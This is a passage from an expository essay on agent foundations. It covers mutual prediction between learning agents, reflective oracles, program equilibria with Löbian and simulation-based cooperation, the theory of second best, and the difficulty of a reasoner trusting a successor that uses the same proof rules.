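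Whether saved results are worth maintaining depends on the agent's future tasks. To decide, the agent has to predict those tasks using the same incomplete model of the world that made saving results necessary.

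## Predicting agents as capable as oneself

An embedded agent can predict a thermostat by simulating it, but it can't do this with another agent that is simulating it, because each simulation would have to contain the other. Faster hardware doesn't help if both agents have it. Limiting an ideal agent's computation therefore doesn't solve this problem. Game theorists worked on it long before anyone wrote about embedded agents.

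### Beliefs with a grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, considered players who repeat a game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and always plays a best reply to its current beliefs. Suppose every prior gives some weight, however small, to the strategies the others actually use, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. Then the players' forecasts become accurate and they end up playing an approximate Nash equilibrium.

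Some small sets of strategies meet the condition. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some unknown round, or forever, but to defect permanently once anyone has defected. The best reply has the same form. For example, a player who expects the other to stop cooperating in round 10 should stop in round 9. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the set no longer meets the condition if tit for tat is added. After a round of mutual defection, a player might then do best to cooperate once, in case the other is playing tit for tat, but no strategy in the set does this.

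### Two optimisers play matching pennies

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that the problem is general. In one example, each player of matching pennies expects the other to use one of three strategies: always heads, always tails, or a fair coin toss every round. If a player thinks all three equally likely, five heads in a row raise the probability of "always heads" to 32/33, or about 97%. Each player would therefore soon learn to predict any of the three. But a player with these beliefs does best with a strategy outside the three, one that exploits the other's first move. The player who wants the coins to match can repeat that move in every later round, and the other player can repeat the opposite.

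Suppose both players do this and both start with heads. From the second round on, the player who wants a match plays heads and the other plays tails. After that round, the matching player has seen both heads and tails, so it concludes that its opponent is tossing a coin. It keeps giving tails a probability of 50%, although the opponent keeps playing tails. It loses every round after the first and, given its beliefs, has no reason to change.

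As Meulemans and colleagues explain, adding the missing strategy to one player's list changes that player's best reply, and the new best reply may be missing from the other player's list. Nachbar proved that in matching pennies and many other games, every list that meets a few mild conditions has this problem. The list must treat the players alike, include simple variants of its strategies, such as swapping heads and tails, and include a non-random version of every random strategy. For any non-random strategy on such a list, the list also contains one that beats it in every round. A player able to learn to predict an opponent using the winning strategy would abandon the losing one, so the losing strategy isn't a best reply.

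Listing every possible strategy doesn't work either, because no forecasting method can predict them all. For any method, there is an opponent that plays heads whenever the method gives heads a probability of at most 50%, and tails otherwise. The forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points in every round. Nachbar concludes only that an open mind isn't enough to guarantee that learning succeeds, not that learning must fail.

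Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, put no restrictions on the players' beliefs or learning methods, but made each player unsure of the other's payoffs. In matching pennies, both players can forecast well only if they randomise. If the first player were certain to play heads, an opponent who predicted this would exploit it, and if the first player predicted the opponent's response, they would no longer play heads. But a perfectly rational player randomises only if both moves are exactly equally good.

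Suppose a match on heads is worth 1 to a player and a match on tails is worth 1.03. The player is indifferent only if it thinks the other player will play heads with probability 1.03/2.03, or about 0.5074. After ten rounds, it has only finitely many possible forecasts. If its payoffs come from a continuous range, the chance that one of these forecasts makes it exactly indifferent is zero.

This argument covers players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead. If the payoffs differ from those of matching pennies by small random amounts, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium. An outside observer may not notice, because the long-run shares of heads and tails can still look like those of an equilibrium.

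The result depends on players optimising exactly. Against a fair coin, the player in the example expects 0.5 from heads and 0.515 from tails. If it treated differences below 0.02 as ties, it could toss a coin too, and both players' forecasts could be right. Low-regret players avoid the difficulty because they respond to past losses without forecasting anyone's behaviour.

### Oracles that may answer at random

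Leike and colleagues solved the grain-of-truth problem for a very large set of strategies by giving all the players access to a reflective oracle, an idea that Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. The oracle answers questions of the form "Does program $T$, given input $x$, output 1 with a probability above $p$?" The program may itself consult the oracle. If $\lambda_T(1 \mid x)$ is the probability that it outputs 1, the oracle has to follow two rules:

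$$\lambda_T(1 \mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{yes}, \qquad \lambda_T(0 \mid x) > 1 - p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no}$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. Consider a program that asks whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no", so that any fixed answer is wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which permits the random answer.

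A player can use the oracle to choose a move. Let $V(H)$ and $V(T)$ be the values of heads and tails, both between 0 and 1. The player describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(H) - V(T) + 1}{2}$$

and asks whether this is above one half. If heads is worth 0.7 and tails 0.3, the probability is 0.7, so the oracle answers "yes" and the player chooses heads. If the two are worth the same, the oracle may answer at random, which makes the player's move random too. In a single round of matching pennies between two such players, the only consistent answers make both of them play heads half the time.

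The solution's set contains every strategy that a program with random bits and this oracle can compute, including all ordinary computable strategies. It also contains best replies to beliefs about the strategies in the set, so these agents can include each other among their hypotheses, which AIXI agents can't do.

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues showed how to approximate one. Their algorithm picks rough answers to the first $k$ questions, checks them by running the programs for $k$ steps, and backtracks if it can't extend them consistently. Every answer eventually settles, though nobody can tell when it has. An oracle that can be approximated this way is called limit-computable, but it is still far beyond what a bounded agent can use.

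Having a grain of truth isn't enough for players to converge to an approximate equilibrium if they must also learn what game they are in. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the other always plays heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds and the second wins one-third. Each could do better, but each starts out nearly certain that any change would reduce its rewards to zero forever, so neither experiments. Thompson sampling solves this problem by having each agent draw one hypothesis at random from its posterior, act as if it were true for a while, and then draw again. Agents that do this explore enough to converge even in an unknown game.

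*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) fills a gap in the 2016 paper, which had not fully proved its claim about Kalai and Lehrer's original setting. It proves that Bayesian players who share a reflective oracle learn to play an approximate equilibrium in any computable repeated game they know. It also explains why the impossibility results don't rule this out. Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because the set of strategies includes some random strategies but no non-random versions of them. Foster and Young's doesn't apply because the payoffs can't be arbitrary real numbers, and because the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two moves exactly equal in value.

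The solution's main weakness is that all the players must use the same oracle. Many oracles satisfy the rules, and the choice of one determines in advance which of the possible consistent sets of beliefs the players will hold. The players therefore start with part of the agreement that learning was supposed to produce. Wyeth and colleagues concede that assuming a shared oracle is hard to justify, but suggest that the assumption may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

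Meulemans and colleagues replace the oracle with a Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor, and they prove that one exists. Their agents can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because each treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Say each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. If an agent believes the other will match its choice with probability $q$, cooperating has an expected payoff of $3q$ and defecting has one of $q + 4(1-q)$, so it cooperates when $q$ is above two-thirds. Whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence in this way is disputed. On the more orthodox view, the agent should defect whatever it expects the other to do, because its choice doesn't cause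 the other's.

### Programs that read each other's code

Software agents may not have to infer each other's strategies from behaviour. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code before moving, whereas the automata in the game-theory section could see only each other's moves. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) gives the example of smart contracts, which are programs that can inspect each other on the blockchain where they run.

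The simplest cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two copies earn 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium even though the game lasts only one round. But if one programmer renames a variable or adds a comment, both programs defect.

Programs can also support too many outcomes. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), program equilibria can achieve the same range of payoffs that the folk theorem allows in repeated games. For instance, one program might always cooperate while the other cooperates 60% of the time, with each set to defect against any program other than its intended partner. The first earns 1.8 on average and the second 3.4, and neither player can gain by switching programs. If each designer instead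 submits the version that favours its own side, the programs don't match, so both defect and each player earns 1. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that this is because programs that ignore each other's code can play any equilibrium of the original game that doesn't involve randomising.

### Cooperating because of a proof

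A more robust program searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Two such programs seem to be stuck, since each is waiting to prove something about the other. Löb's theorem shows that they aren't. In a standard formal system for arithmetic, write $\Box P$ for "the system can prove $P$". The theorem says that

$$\text{if the system proves } \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then it proves } P$$

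Let $P$ be the statement that both programs cooperate. If $P$ has a proof, each program finds it and cooperates, which makes $P$ true. The system can prove this implication, $\Box P \rightarrow P$, so by Löb's theorem it also proves $P$. Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate. As long as the system proves only true statements, such a program never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

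A real program has to stop searching at some point, say after checking all proofs of up to $k$ symbols. In 2019, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, which shows that the programs still cooperate if $k$ is large enough. The proof can fit within the limit because it refers to the other program's search without carrying it out. Writing out that whole search would take more than $k$ symbols, but writing the number $k$ takes only about $\log k$.

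The same reasoning shows that two programs that cooperate by default can both end up defecting. Suppose each program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect, and let $P$ be the statement that both defect. If $P$ has a short enough proof, both programs find it and defect. By the argument above, $P$ does have such a proof, so both defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, presents surprising results of this kind, and its abstract (2022) argues that game theory is still poorly equipped to study them.

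Searching for proofs also takes an enormous amount of computation. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about $10^{1699}$ strings of 1,000 symbols. A designer can make the program try the proof based on Löb's theorem first, which helps when its opponent is a near copy. But before defecting against an unfamiliar program, it still has to rule out every proof up to its limit.

### Copying a simulated opponent

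Programs can cooperate without proofs by simulating each other. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability, such as 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two copies meet, each simulated program may simulate the other, forming a chain, but every program has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately and ending the chain. The chain averages 20 programs, counting the original, and has only about a 0.6% chance of exceeding 100. The last program cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players always cooperate.

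The pair is also an equilibrium. If the opponent cooperates with probability $q$, the program cooperates with probability $0.05 + 0.95q$, and the opponent's expected payoff is

$$3(0.05 + 0.95q) + (1 - q) = 1.15 + 1.85q$$

This is highest at $q = 1$. An opponent that always defects earns 1.15 instead of 3, while the program earns 0.95, slightly less than it would by always defecting.

The table compares the four programs, assuming that proof searches can be long enough.

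| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a copy with variables renamed | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates only with identical code | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Cooperates if it proves the other will | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Cooperates unless it proves the other will defect | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
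| Simulates and copies, with a 5% chance of cooperating outright | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects 95% of the time |

Programs of different designs can sometimes cooperate with each other, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) examines when they do. For example, a simulating program is certain to cooperate if a proof-searching opponent does, so Löb's theorem applies to this pair too. But the simulating program has to run its opponent's whole proof search, so it loses its speed advantage.

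With three players, the expected number of simulations can grow without limit. Each program simulates two others with probability 0.95, so every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the expected number at the tenth level is about 613. Raising the chance of cooperating without simulating above 0.5 keeps the expected total finite, but the program then cooperates more than half the time with opponents that always defect.

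## Whether to start from the ideal agent

The reflective oracle in the previous section solves mutual prediction only for players with far more computing power than any bounded agent has. Researchers disagree about whether such a solution is a useful first step. Some want to solve each problem for an unlimited agent first and add the limits later. Others think the limits are part of the problem, so a solution without them solves a different problem.

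### Chess as the model case

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Unbounded analysis* defends starting with the unlimited agent. An unbounded solution is a program that would solve the problem on an impossibly large computer. The main example is chess, where Claude Shannon described in 1950 a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation. The search is finite because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Shannon then considered programs that stop searching early and score the positions they reach, for instance by counting pieces. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

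Edgar Allan Poe had considered the same problem in 1836 without the idea of a search tree. He correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had a person hidden inside. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because gears can only carry out steps that follow necessarily from one another, and no chess move follows necessarily from the position. More gears would not have answered this objection. Yudkowsky concludes that people who can't describe a program that solves a problem even in principle are confused about what solving it involves.

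Soares and Fallenstein (2014) apply this argument to AI safety in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They say it would be hard to justify confidence in a chess heuristic before understanding search trees, and they want a similarly precise account of what a highly capable AI system has to do before anyone trusts the heuristics inside it. They acknowledge that applications have often come before theory, but argue that theory should come first where mistakes can kill people.

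Some of the later progress in chess did depend on Shannon's ideal. Alpha-beta pruning, for example, skips moves that can't affect the result, and one can prove that it gives the same answer as a full search. Counting pieces can't be justified this way, because a full search determines only whether a position is won, drawn or lost. Programmers had to learn from actual play which features of an unfinished game were worth counting.

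### When the limit changes the problem

Simon put the agent's limits into the task from the start. He called for rational behaviour "compatible with the access to information and the computational capacities" that organisms actually have in the environments where they live (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Russell and Subramanian included the machine in their definition of the best program, and Valiant included a time limit in his definition of learning. Van Rooij and her colleagues objected to Bayesian models of the mind that are intractable even to approximate. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian agents have hypotheses that leave out whatever is too complex for them to model.

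The disagreement is about whether a solution for the unlimited agent has to come first, not about whether to ignore the ideal. Simon began with the economist's model and simplified its parts, and Russell and Subramanian still use maximum expected utility as their criterion.

Yudkowsky's strongest argument is that if we can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power, we can't solve it with less. This holds for a single agent with a fixed problem, because an unlimited agent could always run the bounded agent's program. The argument can fail in a game, where the other players' limits matter too. Someone who studied only unlimited players would conclude that cooperation is impossible in the 100-round prisoner's dilemma, although players with small memories can cooperate.

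### Repairing one fault while others remain

Even a well-defined ideal may be a poor guide to improving an agent that can't reach it. Suppose a program estimates how long a job will take by listing the steps and adding up an estimate for each. It overlooks steps that make up a fifth of the work and overestimates the rest by 25%. For a ten-hour job, it lists steps that take eight hours and estimates that they will take ten, which is the correct total. If a designer fixes the overestimates but not the missing steps, the total falls to eight hours.

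In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result of this kind, known as the theory of second best. Economists knew that perfect competition in every market would be efficient under strict assumptions. It was tempting to infer that an economy should get as close to perfect competition as it can. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, recalls an example from the original article. A small country produces good X and imports goods Y and Z. Without tariffs the outcome would be efficient, but the country has a tariff on Z that it can't remove, so people buy too little Z and too much X. The best tariff on Y then depends on how people use it:

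- If they use Y together with Z, the government should subsidise Y.
- If they use Y together with X, it should tax Y even more heavily than Z.
- If Y is a substitute for both, it should tax Y, but less than Z.

In none of these cases is free trade in Y the best policy.

Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, separates the mathematics from the economics. Someone chooses quantities $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ to maximise a value $F$ under a shared limit $G = 0$. At the best point,

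$$\frac{F_i}{F_n} = \frac{G_i}{G_n} \quad \text{for every } i$$

where $F_i$ is the gain from a little more of $x_i$, and $G_i$ measures how much of the shared limit it uses up. If something forces one of these equations to fail, the best remaining choice will generally violate the others too, even though it would be possible to satisfy them.

For example, suppose an agent divides 30 seconds between looking, planning and checking, and its score is the product of the three times. The best split gives 10 seconds to each and scores 1,000. Now suppose checking always takes twice as long as looking.

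| Plan | Looking | Planning | Checking | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, now out of reach | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s | 1,000 |
| Best available | 6.7 s | 10 s | 13.3 s | 889 |
| Keeps planning equal to checking, as in the ideal | 6 s | 12 s | 12 s | 864 |

Wiens stresses that the theorem applies only when a shortage constrains the balance between two quantities, such as checking and looking. If the agent merely has 15 seconds instead of 30, it should still divide them equally. Schwarz's *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* adds that the theorem is about ratios rather than amounts. In the table, for instance, planning keeps its ideal ten seconds under the best available plan.

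Schwarz also suggests that the best achievable state may be the closest to the ideal after all, if we measure closeness only by things that are valuable in themselves, whose values add up, and of which more is always better. This is plausible, but it doesn't help much with designing agents. Properties such as consistency and depth of search are mostly means to better decisions, and how much each one helps usually depends on the others.

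Two cases from earlier sections fit this pattern. Grünwald and van Ommen's learner, which had the wrong model, predicted better when it gave the data less weight than Bayes' rule requires. Camara's expedition leader, who lacked the computing power to find the best routes, did far better by giving up consistency.

The theorem also has an exception for parts of a system that don't affect one another. Lipsey accepts this but knows of few, if any, demonstrated cases in real economies. The exception may apply more often in software, since engineers can build components to be independent.

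Often nobody knows in which direction the remaining faults bias the result. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that, under quite general assumptions, it is then best to satisfy the ideal's conditions wherever possible. Suppose the job-planning program were equally likely to list 80% or 120% of the work. To minimise its average squared error, the designer should multiply correct estimates of the steps by about 0.96, so leaving them unchanged would be nearly optimal. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, rejects Ng's conclusion and maintains that the effect of any single change depends on its context. Lipsey's advice seems better for the planner, because people and programs forget steps more often than they invent them, so the designer knows the likely direction of the error.

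### Becoming less incoherent

In probability theory, some steps towards the ideal are guaranteed to help. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel studied agents whose probabilities are incoherent, meaning they break the laws of probability. They measured an agent's incoherence by how far its probabilities are from the nearest coherent ones.

Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.8 and no rain a probability of 0.4. It is willing to pay 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. If it buys both, it spends $1.20 and gets back one dollar, so it loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. We can measure the agent's inaccuracy by squaring the difference between each probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, and adding the results.

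| Probability of rain | Probability of no rain | Certain loss | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 20 cents | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 10 cents | 0.185 | 0.985 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | None | 0.180 | 0.980 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | None | 0.080 | 1.280 |

The nearest coherent pair is 0.7 and 0.3. As the agent moves straight towards it, its certain loss shrinks and it becomes more accurate in either kind of weather. De Bona and Staffel proved that every incoherent agent has a path to coherence with both benefits, for suitable measures of accuracy and loss. In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, Staffel (2015) compared several measures of incoherence and favoured one based on betting losses and a matching one based on distance. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, argues that Staffel's explanation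 of why less incoherence is better needs a small adjustment.

In the bottom row, the agent can't change its belief about rain and repairs only the other one. It no longer faces a certain loss, but if it rains on half of such days, its average error rises from 0.60 to 0.68. Changing both beliefs, to 0.7 and 0.3, would have lowered the error to 0.58. The error rises because the belief about rain is still too high, and the second belief had partly made up for that. De Bona and Staffel's result is compatible with the theory of second best because in their theorem the agent can adjust all its beliefs together.

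A bounded agent may also be unable to tell which direction is right. For instance, it can't tell whether to raise or lower its probability for a claim about a remote digit of π until it has computed the digit.

### Which ideals can guide a bounded agent

The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes a standard for judging performance from advice on how to perform. Peano's axioms, for example, define correct arithmetic but are not advice for teaching children to add. An ideal agent can likewise be the right standard for judging decisions without showing a designer what to build. It can also serve as a guide only if agents come closer to it as their resources grow.

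The exact posterior usually meets this condition, because longer sampling runs get closer to it. So does perfect chess, because a large enough computer could finish Shannon's search. In such cases the ideal defines what more computation should achieve, though the designer still needs to know how quickly the agent approaches it.

Some attractive ideals are not limits that a program can approach. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a prior over mathematical statements that a bounded reasoner could approximate roughly at first and then refine. Hutter and colleagues defined a desirable prior in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that year that no computable method can approximate it. Garrabrant and colleagues later obtained a limit that a program can approach, because they did not require certainty about every true generalisation.

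The same thing can happen when the limit is a penalty. In Abreu and Rubinstein's games, even the smallest penalty on memory rules out many equilibria. A modeller can look for such jumps by lowering the penalty towards zero and checking whether the bounded model's results approach the ideal model's.

An ideal can also be too vague to approach. Yudkowsky imagines a theory of chess built on the "ideal goodness" of each move, with no account of what determines that goodness. His test is whether one could write the program for an impossibly large computer. A theorist could make the same mistake with an agent that can damage its own hardware, by adding a term to its utility for all the effects of its actions on itself without explaining how to calculate it.

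In other cases the problem disappears when computation is unlimited. An agent that can finish any computation instantly never has to decide how long to think. Similarly, an agent deciding whether to build a successor could simulate everything the successor would do. But as Soares and Fallenstein point out, if the parent can work out every action in advance, the successor isn't smarter than the parent. Yudkowsky treats exact simulation as a bad unbounded solution, and suggests that a paper being too easy to write is a warning sign. He proposes identifying what the idealisation removed and making it a requirement. In this case, the parent must be able to approve a successor without predicting each of its actions, though it may still search for proofs without limit.

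This version of the problem is still hard. The parent would like to reason that its successor uses the same rules of proof, so whatever the successor proves is true. To do so, it would have to prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$ for every statement $P$, in the notation of the previous section. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove every $P$, including the false ones. More computing power doesn't remove this obstacle. Soares and Fallenstein report that many such obstacles carry over to early probabilistic versions, so the difficulty may not be peculiar to agents that reason by formal proof. Researchers found it by studying an agent with unlimited time for proofs, but only after they had ruled out a parent large enough to simulate its successor.
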